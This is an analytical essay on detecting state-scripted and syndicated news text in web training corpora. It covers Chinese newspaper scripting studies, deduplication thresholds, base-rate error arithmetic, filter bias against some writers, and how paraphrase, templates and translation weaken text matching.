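Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected about 2.5 million documents that the main French news media published online in 2013. One program sorted them into about 25,000 news stories. Another compared each article with everything published earlier on the same story and marked identical passages. It found that 32.6% of the text was original and that more than 73% of the articles contained at least some text from another outlet. Text from news agencies, which outlets receive by subscription, appeared in six outlets on average. The true amount of copying is higher because the second program missed reworded passages.

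Speed and a missing credit are not reliable signs of central control, because both were common in this ordinary commercial copying. For a quarter of the stories, another outlet published the news online in under four minutes. Excluding agency text, outlets copied 16% of the average article from one another, and only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied.

Near-uniform political coverage can come from a shared supplier, without any instruction from a government. The Dutch press, for example, depends heavily on the news agency ANP. In *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) compared 247,161 Dutch news articles from one year with 119,452 agency items and concluded that the agency was responsible for up to 75% of online articles. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* looked only at political news in Dutch national newspapers and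 found that the online editions were highly similar because they relied on ANP.

### Ten newspapers on the same day

*The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* is the main attempt to separate scripts from ordinary syndication. The researchers analysed over 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 by 46 local Party and commercial newspapers. According to SCCEI, they looked for groups of similar articles that at least 10 papers had published on the same day, then checked the pattern against the leaked propaganda directives. Weather reports and soccer news, which papers commonly syndicate, rarely formed groups that large.

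By this measure, scripting increased over the decade:

| Share of articles classed as scripted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Party newspapers, all pages | 6.1% (2012) | 7.8% (2022) |
| Party newspapers, front page | 6.7% (2012) | 20.3% (2021) |
| Commercial newspapers | 2% (2012) | 4% (2022) |

The figures for commercial papers are uncertain, because SCCEI's brief also gives them as 4% and 6%. The rise across all pages of the Party papers overstates the growth in scripted articles, because those papers were also publishing fewer articles overall. A fall of about 22% in their total output would produce the same rise even if the number of scripted articles stayed the same. The front-page increase is much too large to explain this way, unless the number of front-page articles fell by about two-thirds.

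On nine days out of ten, over 80% of Party newspapers ran at least one scripted article. During the annual Two Sessions meetings and the five-yearly Party congresses, the scripted share rose above 50% in Party papers and above 30% in commercial ones. About 10% of headline articles on the news portal Sina.com were scripted between 2012 and 2019, or two to three a day. Newspapers also made fewer changes to the scripts as the decade went on, which should have made later scripted articles easier to match.

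### Orders or popularity?

A rule that only counts newspapers can't distinguish an ordered story from a popular one. Suppose nobody gives orders and each of the 46 editors decides independently whether to run an agency story. The table shows the probability that 10 or more papers run it.

| Chance that each editor runs the story | Chance that 10 or more papers run it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 13,000 |
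| 10% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 92% |

The rule reliably excludes stories that few editors want, but not stories that many want. Weather and soccer reports are mostly of regional interest, and an editor in Guangdong has little reason to print Beijing's forecast. A harder test would use stories that editors everywhere would choose to print, such as an Olympic gold medal. SCCEI notes that Olympics coverage was frequently scripted, although local sports results seldom were. The Olympics may well interest both the propaganda authorities and readers, so a large same-day group is the weakest evidence of an order for stories like these.

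The leaked directives could help measure the rule's errors, but neither SCCEI's brief nor the paper's abstract gives its precision or recall. When a large group of copies follows a directive ordering newspapers to print the article, the directive confirms that the group was scripted, but a group with no matching directive may also have been scripted, because the order may not have leaked. Directives are therefore more useful for measuring recall than precision, and an investigator needs to know the rule's precision to separate scripts from popular stories.

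The early coverage of COVID-19 is harder to explain by popularity. The researchers examined 1.07 million articles that 708 newspapers published between 30 December 2019 and 1 May 2020. Before Wuhan's lockdown on 23 January, the papers generally published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, nearly all of them scripted. Daily coverage reached 1,250 articles on 21 January and settled at 10,000 to 15,000 after the lockdown. Independent reporting lagged behind public interest, as measured by Baidu searches. Editors who were free to follow their readers' interest would probably have printed many different articles, not a few copies of the same ones. An investigator should therefore count the independent articles on a subject as well as the copies.

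Chinese websites also have less choice than French ones, even when nobody orders them to run a particular article. China Media Project (2025) describes an official list of 1,456 government-run outlets whose content other sites can legally republish. A site that republishes an article from one of these outlets chose it, so the article isn't necessarily scripted. But the state restricted the site's options, which makes the distinction between scripted and syndicated text less clear.

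This uncertainty also affects the search of CulturaX. Waight and colleagues took most of their reference set from the newspaper study, and they describe those articles as "predicted" to be responses to a directive. If some were just popular agency stories, pages that reprinted them voluntarily would also have counted as matches. The text would usually still come from a state agency, but it may have been published without an order.

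### Evidence beyond wording

Other evidence can narrow down the explanations for a group of copies, though most of it also has an innocent interpretation.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publication within hours | The outlets probably had a common source | An agency sent out a story |
| A large number of outlets | The text spread widely | Many editors wanted it |
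| A common owner | One person or body could have given the order | A newspaper chain shares articles |
| No credit line | Readers can't see who wrote the text | Outlets often omit credits |
| Shared servers or accounts | The sites may have one operator | Unrelated sites use the same hosting company |
| A leaked order | Somebody told outlets what to publish | None, if the order is genuine and matches the text |

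Finding all three of these signs is not much stronger evidence of scripting than finding one, because a popular agency story can also appear quickly, in many outlets and without credit. A credit line doesn't rule out scripting. In China, scripted articles commonly come from Xinhua, so a newspaper could credit the agency accurately and still have printed the article under orders.

Ownership is most useful as evidence when it differs between outlets. It can't distinguish Chinese newspapers from one another, because all of them require dominant state ownership (Qin, Stromberg and Wu, 2016). In a country with many private publishers, identical articles that appeared only in one owner's titles would suggest that the owner decided to run them, though the reason might be commercial, such as saving money by sharing one reporter's work.

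Shared infrastructure can connect sites that don't share wording. Two sites that use the same advertising account are more likely to have the same operator than two that use the same hosting company. But a training corpus doesn't normally include such technical records, so investigators have to collect them separately, perhaps before a site shuts down.

A leaked order is the only evidence in the table that directly shows that an instruction was given, but many leaked orders don't involve scripts. China Digital Times (2013), the website that supplied the directives for the newspaper study, published one from Beijing's propaganda department telling outlets not to report broken glass at the Mao memorial on Tiananmen Square. Outlets follow an order like this by leaving the story out, so a search for copied text won't detect it.

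Other orders produce coordinated text that varies in wording. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor* describes instructions issued after Dr. Li's death during the pandemic. Officials told news websites not to send push notifications about the death and had paid commenters flood social media with distracting messages. The commenters had instructions to conceal their identity and avoid "crude patriotism". If they wrote their own messages, word matching would probably miss the campaign, although the leaked instructions prove it existed.

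### Are domain lists a useful shortcut?

Blocking a list of government and news websites would be much simpler than investigating each group of copies. To see how many matches such a list would cover, Waight and colleagues combined Chinese government domains with 3,383 mainland Chinese news websites. These sites supplied 12.2% of the matched documents in CulturaX and 7.64% of all its Chinese documents.

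The list therefore has a recall of 12.2% for matched text. If the percentages apply to the whole Chinese corpus, including the parts without usable web addresses, blocking the listed sites would remove about 14.5 million documents, of which only about 380,000 were matches. That is a precision of 2.6%, compared with 1.64% for a random selection of documents. Some of the other 14.1 million may also contain state-coordinated text that was missing from the reference sets, but the list can't identify which.

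A shorter list would cover even less. The ten domains with the most matches account for only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matched documents. They include the websites of Xinhua and China's State Council, but also those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Spammers may have filled some of these commercial sites with copied articles, but this is a guess. Restricting the search to political subjects doesn't help, because most matched documents that mention political leaders or institutions also came from outside the listed domains.

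Waight and colleagues think 12.2% is probably too low, because their list omits some government and news sites. Even a complete list would miss a government text if deduplication had kept a private website's copy instead of the original. Domain lists are better suited to networks like Pravda, whose operators control entire websites.

### Judging the group before the document

Software can also judge a group of texts as a whole. In Wang and Rambow (2024), in *Clustering Document Parts*, the starting point is that nobody can recognise an influence campaign from a single document. Their method looks for claims that recur across documents, even if the wording differs:

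1. A program splits each document into sentences and computes an embedding for each sentence.
2. It groups similar sentences, repeating the process with different settings for a total of 135 runs.
3. A classifier decides whether each group belongs to a campaign. It uses 95 general measurements of language and seven measurements of the group, including its size, the similarity of its sentences and how often they share phrases.
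4. The program flags a document if its sentences appear often enough in the groups that the classifier selected.

The researchers needed documents that experts had labelled to train the classifier. They counted a group as part of a campaign if at least 95% of its sentences came from documents with that label.

Wang and Rambow tested the method on English translations of French news articles, tweets, blogs and forum posts from the first half of 2022. The campaign spread the false story about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The test set had 1,333 documents, 56 of which belonged to the campaign.

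| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify each document directly | 77.3% | 37.9% | 50.7% |
| Group whole documents | 94.1% | 28.6% | 43.8% |
| Group sentences | 86.5% | 70.7% | 77.8% |

Grouping sentences found far more of the campaign than the other methods, but it helped least with news articles. On average over five runs, the direct classifier missed all 11 campaign tweets, while the sentence method missed 3. Of the campaign's 24 news articles, the direct classifier missed 11.4 and the sentence method 10.4. Wang and Rambow acknowledge that they spent little time improving the direct classifier, so a better one might reduce the overall gap.

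The campaign was also unusually easy to recognise by its subject. Over 99% of its documents used terms such as "biolab" or "biological weapons", compared with just under 3% of the others. If those rates held in the test set, a keyword search would have an F1 of about 74%, nearly as high as the sentence method's. The researchers kept vocabulary out of the classifier so that it wouldn't depend on these terms. But the embeddings still grouped sentences by meaning, and most of the innocent documents in the test were about other aspects of the war.

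The results therefore don't establish that the method can tell a campaign from independent coverage of the same claim or from a widely reprinted agency story, since either of these could also produce large groups of similar sentences. Wang and Rambow had only one campaign and did not test the method on an entirely new dataset. They suspect that some of the method's mistakes involved articles exposing the campaign, which have to repeat the bioweapons story to refute it.

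## How many innocent documents are flagged, and where should the threshold sit?

About 4% of the documents in Wang and Rambow's test belonged to the campaign. Scripted text is probably rarer than that in most web corpora, and as it gets rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong.

### The base-rate problem

The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. Suppose 1% of them, or 1.89 million, are scripted, and a detector with 90% recall finds 1.7 million of those. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1.87 million of the 187 million innocent documents, so only about 48% of the documents it flags are scripted. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the number of innocent documents flagged to 187,000 and raises that share to about 90%.

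If s is the share of scripted documents, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F). The table gives precision at 90% recall.

| Share scripted | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |

One detector can be reliable on some subjects and nearly useless on others. If 10% of pages about party meetings were scripted but only 0.1% of pages about soccer, and a detector had a 1% false-positive rate, 91% of the party-meeting pages it flagged would be scripted, compared with 8% of the soccer pages it flagged.

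Detectors of machine-written text show that very low false-positive rates are possible. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts, a rate of 0.02%. But one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Across 187 million innocent documents, that range is equivalent to about 900 to 206,000 wrong flags. If a test finds no errors in n innocent documents, the rate is probably below 3/n, so a claim that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 innocent documents with no errors.

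Requiring a low false-positive rate can also reduce recall. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors of machine-written text. When they capped the false-positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect such text.

### False links and chained clusters

A search without a reference set has to compare pairs of documents, and true matches are much rarer among pairs than scripted documents are among documents. In the NEWS-COPY test set, which Silcock and colleagues labelled by hand, 54,996 of about 101 million pairs were copies, or about 1 in 1,800. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would create about 101,000 false links, nearly twice the number of true ones. Even with perfect recall, precision would be only 35%, and raising it to 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 16,500.

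At a fixed false-positive rate, a larger corpus produces more false links for each true one. Doubling the number of documents roughly doubles the number of true pairs, if each text still has the same number of copies, but it quadruples the number of pairs to judge. The Chinese part of CulturaX has 18 quadrillion pairs, so a false-positive rate of one in a billion would produce 18 million false links.

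A false link does more damage when a program treats all linked documents as one cluster. Suppose two agency stories each ran in six newspapers. One false link between them creates a single group of twelve newspapers. That group would meet the ten-newspaper rule for scripting, although neither story would have met it alone.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) clustered documents this way and skipped the check for false matches to favor recall. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* does check each link, which makes chains rarer but can't rule them out. Two pages that are each 0.8 similar to a third may be only 0.6 similar to each other, and a longer chain can join pages with no text in common.

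Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, measured the effect on databases where several records may describe the same thing. In their example, a sushi restaurant in Portland shares its name with one in Seattle. A third record contains only the name, so it matches both, and the program merges the two restaurants without comparing them. In a web corpus, a digest page that reprints two unrelated articles could connect their clusters in the same way.

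On a benchmark of 5 million records, this kind of chaining reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. Pavani and colleagues restored it to 0.667 by comparing up to three representatives of each cluster before a merger and cancelling the merger if any pair failed to match. But on a small set of bibliographic records, where most links were correct, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by connecting records that the program had not linked directly.

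Another remedy is community detection, which splits clusters at their weak connections. If all six copies of each agency story link to one another, each story has 15 internal links but only one false link to the other story, so the algorithm can separate them. When Silcock and colleagues turned this step off, the adjusted Rand index fell by 6.0 points for MinHash and 4.8 for the full n-gram comparison. The bi-encoder's score didn't change, which suggests that few of its false links joined separate clusters.

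But community detection can also discard good links. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), a study of record matching, warns that the method might overlook a single high-scoring link because the documents around it have too few other links. A script that appeared on only two sites would have just one link, so the method might miss it.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on what a developer will do with the flagged documents. Let p be the probability that a document is scripted, C_FP the cost of acting on an innocent document, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a scripted one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of leaving the document alone is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

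p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Nobody has measured these harms for scripted text, so the figures below are invented. A value of 1 equals the harm one scripted document does if it stays in the corpus unmarked.

| Action | C_FP | C_FN | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Downweighting to half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Tagging | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Removing an innocent document may delete the only page about a village or a minor court case, so the example gives that mistake a large penalty. Tagging keeps the text, and a wrong tag gives the model false information only about the text's source. C_FN is also lower for downweighting and tagging than for removal, because they would have prevented only part of the harm from a missed document.

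Downweighting doesn't automatically justify a lower threshold. If halving a document's weight did half the damage of removal when the document is innocent (4.5 instead of 9) and prevented half the harm when it is scripted (0.5 instead of 1), the threshold would still be 0.90. The lower threshold in the table assumes that a model can learn most of what it would from an innocent document even at half weight.

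The rule requires a probability rather than a similarity score, and each document must meet it individually, not just the flagged documents on average. For example, documents in the lowest band of the CulturaX check would fall below 0.90 even if every copied passage came from a script, because the stricter assistant found copying in only 85.6% of pairs in that band.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to consider what harm could follow from keeping or removing each of 500 sentences from Common Crawl, then decide whether to remove it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that training data filters flagged. The sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so that figure may not hold for flagged text in general. It still suggests that these filters flag text on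 much weaker grounds than a person who considers both risks would need to remove it.

### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between writers. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the banned-word list that C4's makers used to discard pages. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

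In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), a classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is only a rough figure for the dialect because the classifier made many mistakes, for example on lists of search terms and musicians' names. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white American English.

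In the newer audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 word list still gave uneven results. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. These rates count correct flags as well as mistaken ones, but the students' judgements suggest that many of the flags were unnecessary.

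The best-known evidence on machine-text detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 English essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays from the Chinese forum and 5% of the American ones. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), 89 of the 91 forum essays were flagged by at least one detector.

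The researchers suspected that the detectors were flagging essays for their limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable to a language model. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

Newer tests give mixed results:

- Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector. Grammatical errors made those writers' essays less predictable, not more. But the simplest detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, so its errors fell on a genre instead.
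- *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged essays by learners of English more often.
- Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 104,752 manuscripts by non-native writers from before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers used the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector, so the highest rates may reflect a badly placed threshold more than bias.
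- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. They left out all non-English text, and one of them works at Pangram's maker.
- Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of other posts.

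Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited. Editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The recent results are good news for users of the best systems, but they don't show that any given detector treats writers equally.

None of these researchers tested a detector of scripted text. Word matching doesn't measure predictability, so it wouldn't necessarily put language learners at a disadvantage. The writers most at risk are probably those whose work requires official phrases, such as county clerks and lawyers who quote regulations. Suppose they wrote 5% of the innocent documents, and a detector flagged 1% of their documents but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate would be just under 0.1%, but about half of the false positives would be documents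 by these writers. An investigator would notice this only by measuring the rate for each group separately.

### Estimating the errors from a sample

Nobody can label 189 million documents by hand, but an investigator can sort them into bands by score, read a random sample from each band, and multiply the share found to be scripted by the size of the band. Here is an example with invented figures:

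| Score | Documents | Read | Scripted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 0.5 million | 200 | 190 | 475,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 million | 200 | 160 | 400,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 million | 200 | 80 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 7 million | 400 | 8 | 140,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 180 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags 2 million documents, of which an estimated 1.275 million are scripted, so precision is about 64%. Pooling the 600 flagged documents that people read would give 72%, because the band with the most errors has twice as many documents as each of the others, but people read the same number from each.

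The bands also give the probabilities needed for the cost rule, which are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 in the top three bands. Under the invented costs above, the minimum score would be 0.5 for removing a document, 0.3 for downweighting it and 0.2 for tagging it.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed scripts are spread among 187 million unflagged documents. The recall estimated from the table is 90%, or 1.275 million of 1.415 million scripts. But the readers checked only 1,000 documents in the bottom band, and finding no scripts there is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. That would mean 540,000 more missed scripts and a recall of 65%. If the readers had found one script, it would have represented 180,000 and lowered the estimate to 80%. Reading more flagged documents would improve the estimate of precision but would not reduce this uncertainty.

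The investigator also has to check that precision rises with the score. Deas and colleagues had speakers of African American Language read documents from several score bands of their classifier. The readers confirmed features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents scoring 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those scoring above 0.9. Weighting the bands by size gives an overall precision of about 42%, and raising the threshold would have lowered it.

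All of this assumes that the readers can recognise the text they are looking for. Researchers who study machine-written text can measure false positives on documents from before ChatGPT, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did. That study couldn't estimate how many machine-written essays the detectors missed, because the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI. Script detection has no such cut-off date, because the Chinese state was already scripting news when the earliest pages in these studies appeared. Leaked directives could help test recall, but only for the scripts they ordered.

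Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the share of scripted text in a corpus, even when many individual flags are wrong. The estimated share is (flagged share − F) / (R − F). In the opening example, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.89% of the corpus, and the formula gives the correct share of 1%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimated false positives from crawls before 2022 and misses from four labelled benchmarks. They also let the error rates vary by language, which mattered because one detector caught only 15% of the non-English machine text in a benchmark. They concluded that about 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026.

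Scripted text is probably much rarer, which makes the correction more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.5% instead of 1% in the opening example, the same number of flags would mean that only 0.44% of the corpus was scripted.

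## Does detection survive paraphrase, translation and machine rewriting?

A detector's recall depends on how much a copy differs from its original. An editor may change a few words, a campaign may fill in a template, and a translator may change every word. The operators of the CopyCop sites used a language model to rewrite whole articles.

### How quickly light editing breaks word sequences

Suppose someone edits a script by replacing words at random, keeping each word with probability p. A five-word sequence survives only if all five of its words do, which happens with probability p⁵. If the script and the copy each have N sequences, they share about Np⁵ of them:

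- Cosine similarity = Np⁵ / √(N × N) = p⁵
- Jaccard similarity = Np⁵ / (2N − Np⁵) = p⁵ / (2 − p⁵)

Containment is also p⁵. The last two columns of the table give the chance that MinHash with banding flags the pair as a possible match. They use the two settings compared in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb and 450 bands of 20 for RefinedWeb.

| Words kept | Cosine | Jaccard | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
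|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 30% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 in 33,000 | practically 0 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1 in 14 million | practically 0 |

A copy with one word in ten replaced still scores far above the 0.2 cosine cut-off that Waight and colleagues used on CulturaX, but FineWeb's MinHash setting finds it only about 1% of the time. Both methods miss a copy with three words in ten replaced, because the cosine cut-off stops working once more than about 28% of the words are replaced. RefinedWeb's setting uses 80 times as many hashes as FineWeb's, but this only makes the detection rate fall more steeply as more words are replaced.

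These figures assume that the page contains only the copied text. On a 2,500-word page, an unedited 500-word script has a cosine of 0.45, and editing multiplies that by p⁵. The cosine falls below the 0.2 cut-off once about 15% of the script's words have changed.

Deduplication is harder because the pipeline compares the copies with one another and may not have the original. If two newspapers each keep 90% of the words and make their changes independently, both keep a given word only 81% of the time. The Jaccard similarity between their versions is 0.21, and a pipeline using 14 bands of 8 hashes would flag the pair as a possible match about once in 18,000 tries. If forty newspapers each edited the script this lightly, the pipeline would have roughly a 96% chance of retaining all forty versions.

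Searching for short phrases is much more robust. With 90% of words kept, an eight-word phrase survives 43% of the time, so an investigator who searched for ten separate phrases from the script would find at least one in more than 99% of copies. Even with 70% kept, the search would find at least one in about 45% of copies. Some of the phrases will also appear in unrelated pages, so each hit needs checking.

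The model somewhat underestimates how well longer word sequences survive human editing, which isn't random. In NEWS-COPY, a set of hand-labelled newspaper articles, pairs of copies had an average Jaccard similarity of 30% on three-word sequences, which corresponds to p = 0.77. At that value the model predicts 16% on five-word sequences, but the measured average was 23%. This is probably because editors cut or rewrite whole sentences and leave others alone, and because some newspapers edited much more than others. The model may be more accurate for a program that swaps words throughout a text.

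### Template substitution in the 2017 net-neutrality comments

The best-documented case of such swapping is in the public comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery.

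Jeff Kao downloaded them and published his analysis in HackerNoon (2017). Removing exact duplicates left 2,955,182 different texts. Kao then represented each text by the average of its words' vectors and grouped texts whose averages were close. Synonyms have similar vectors, so swapping one for another barely changes the average.

In the largest group of comments in favour of repeal, nearly every comment was unique, whereas most other groups contained a lot of repeated language. Yet the comments in this group all made the same argument in the same tone. Kao lined up their sentences and found a common template in which a program had filled each position from a short list of interchangeable terms. About 1.3 million comments fitted the template.

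A small template can produce many texts. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) calculates that one set of keywords allows 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. Ten more blanks with four options each would raise that to about 1.5 billion. A search for exact copies finds almost none of these texts, and Kao notes that two comments from the same template often had very different wording.

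Kao credits the discovery of the campaign to clustering comments by meaning, but the clusters alone would have been weak evidence, since thousands of people who agree with each other also write similar comments. The recovered template is much stronger evidence, because independent writers would hardly ever produce whole comments that follow the same pattern in every sentence and draw every variation from the same short lists. The campaign's size also helped, since thirty comments instead of 1.3 million might not have formed a noticeable cluster.

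The New York attorney general's office later reached a far higher count, finding that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press). According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, and a single college student in California had apparently submitted about 7.7 million more.

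Kao counted comments from one disguised template, whereas the attorney general counted comments that misrepresented who was speaking, whatever their wording. The difference between their totals therefore doesn't mean that Kao's method missed more than 90% of what it was looking for. Text analysis can't establish who was speaking. The Technology Policy Institute points out that a comment assembled from a template isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. Kao also found suspicious campaigns on both sides, and many supporters of net neutrality had started from a form letter and then changed it.

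### Full paraphrase

In a full paraphrase, the writer rebuilds the sentences and keeps only the content. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (version published in January 2026) measures how much wording survives when three language models paraphrase 100-token passages, each containing 97 four-token sequences. On average, 7.7 of these sequences survived in Llama 3 8B's paraphrases, 15.5 in Mistral 7B's and 29.4 in GPT-4o's.

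Five-word sequences survive less often than four-token ones, so the average cosine similarity would be below about 0.08 for the Llama paraphrases and 0.16 for the Mistral ones, both under the 0.2 cut-off. GPT-4o's paraphrases could average above or below it, but only if each were the only text on its page. The results varied widely between passages, so a word search over a large campaign would still find some of the paraphrases.

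Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, found that simple paraphrasing defeated the detectors of machine-written text available at the time. They proposed that a company store everything its model writes and compare a suspicious text with the stored passages by meaning. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls this method fairly robust to paraphrase, but notes that only the model's owner can use it. The survey also cites a test in which five successive rounds of paraphrasing reduced the method's accuracy by 75%. Nobody established whether this happened because the meaning had changed or because the matching program had failed to recognise it.

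An investigator with a reference set of known scripts is in much the same position as that company, because both can compare a reworded copy with the originals.

The other early work, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), dealt with leaked test questions. It showed that models trained on reworded test questions could match GPT-4's scores on three widely used benchmarks. Searching for shared n-grams also caused false alarms, for example when two different multiple-choice questions had the same answer options.

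More than two years later, word matching hadn't improved much. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published procedures to the equivalent test questions that they had found by embedding search:

| Procedure | Programming contest problems removed | Basic Python problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

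Many of these pairs were independent versions of the same exercise, so word matching would miss a smaller share of paraphrased copies of a single text than it missed here. Among the closest candidates from the embedding search, almost none of those with lower similarity scores were true equivalents. The share reached 60% to 85% only at scores above 0.8.

Machine rewriting also affects stylometry, since it can replace the writer's habits with the model's, which unrelated publishers may share.

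### Translation

Translation removes nearly all shared word sequences. Names, figures and web addresses may remain, but these also match between independent reports of the same event. MinHash, suffix arrays and n-gram cosine similarity therefore can't link a Russian article to its French version unless someone first translates both into one language. Even then, two translations of the same sentence usually differ, so the task becomes finding paraphrases.

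Multilingual embeddings are a more direct way to match text across languages. *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online* (Hanley, 2025) describes a system trained on 54 languages for following stories across more than 40,000 news sites. Its vectors work at several levels of detail, so a program can check separately whether two articles share an event, a topic or a broad theme. On a standard set of article pairs, the system's scores had a correlation of 0.833 with human ratings of similarity.

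That is a good result, but the raters were judging whether articles covered the same news. A translated script and an independent report on the same speech could both earn a high rating. None of these studies reports how many translated copies such a system finds, or how often it mislabels independent coverage as a translation. These are probably the most important missing measurements for a network like Pravda, which publishes in dozens of languages.

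### Tracking stories and stances across 4,000 sites

When rewriting has removed the original wording, an investigator can still look at which sites publish the same stories, in what order, and with what attitude. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) does this for 29 million articles that 4,076 English-language news sites published between January 2022 and July 2023. It uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to class 2,061 of the sites as reliable, 1,012 as mixed and 1,003 as unreliable.

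Their system works in four steps:

1. It splits the articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words and computes an embedding for each.
2. It groups passages with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 or more and discards groups that come mostly from one site. This left 146,212 stories.
3. A second model judges whether each passage is for, against or neutral towards the people and things it mentions.
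4. An algorithm called NETINF uses publication dates to infer which sites tend to pick up stories from which others.

In a check of 30 story groups, 99.3% of passages belonged where the program had put them. But on a separate set of article pairs, the best F1 for deciding whether two articles told the same story was 0.793, so the program makes many more mistakes on single pairs than the first check suggests.

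This approach recovers relationships that a search for copied text could miss. The NETINF analysis found a group of right-leaning sites, all owned by Metric Media, that present themselves as local newspapers. It also identified the sites with the most influence in spreading anti-vaccine and anti-Ukrainian material, including RT and Sputnik for the latter. Stance partly distinguished unreliable sites from reliable ones, since 31.9% of articles on unreliable sites were against Ukraine, compared with 12.9% on reliable ones.

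Two sites will often cover the same story because it is news, so a shared story is weak evidence of coordination. Reliable and unreliable sites had 91,390 stories in common, or 62.5% of the total, including the invasion of Ukraine and the Republican primary. Agreement in stance adds only a little evidence, because there are three possible stances and independent writers with similar politics will often choose the same one.

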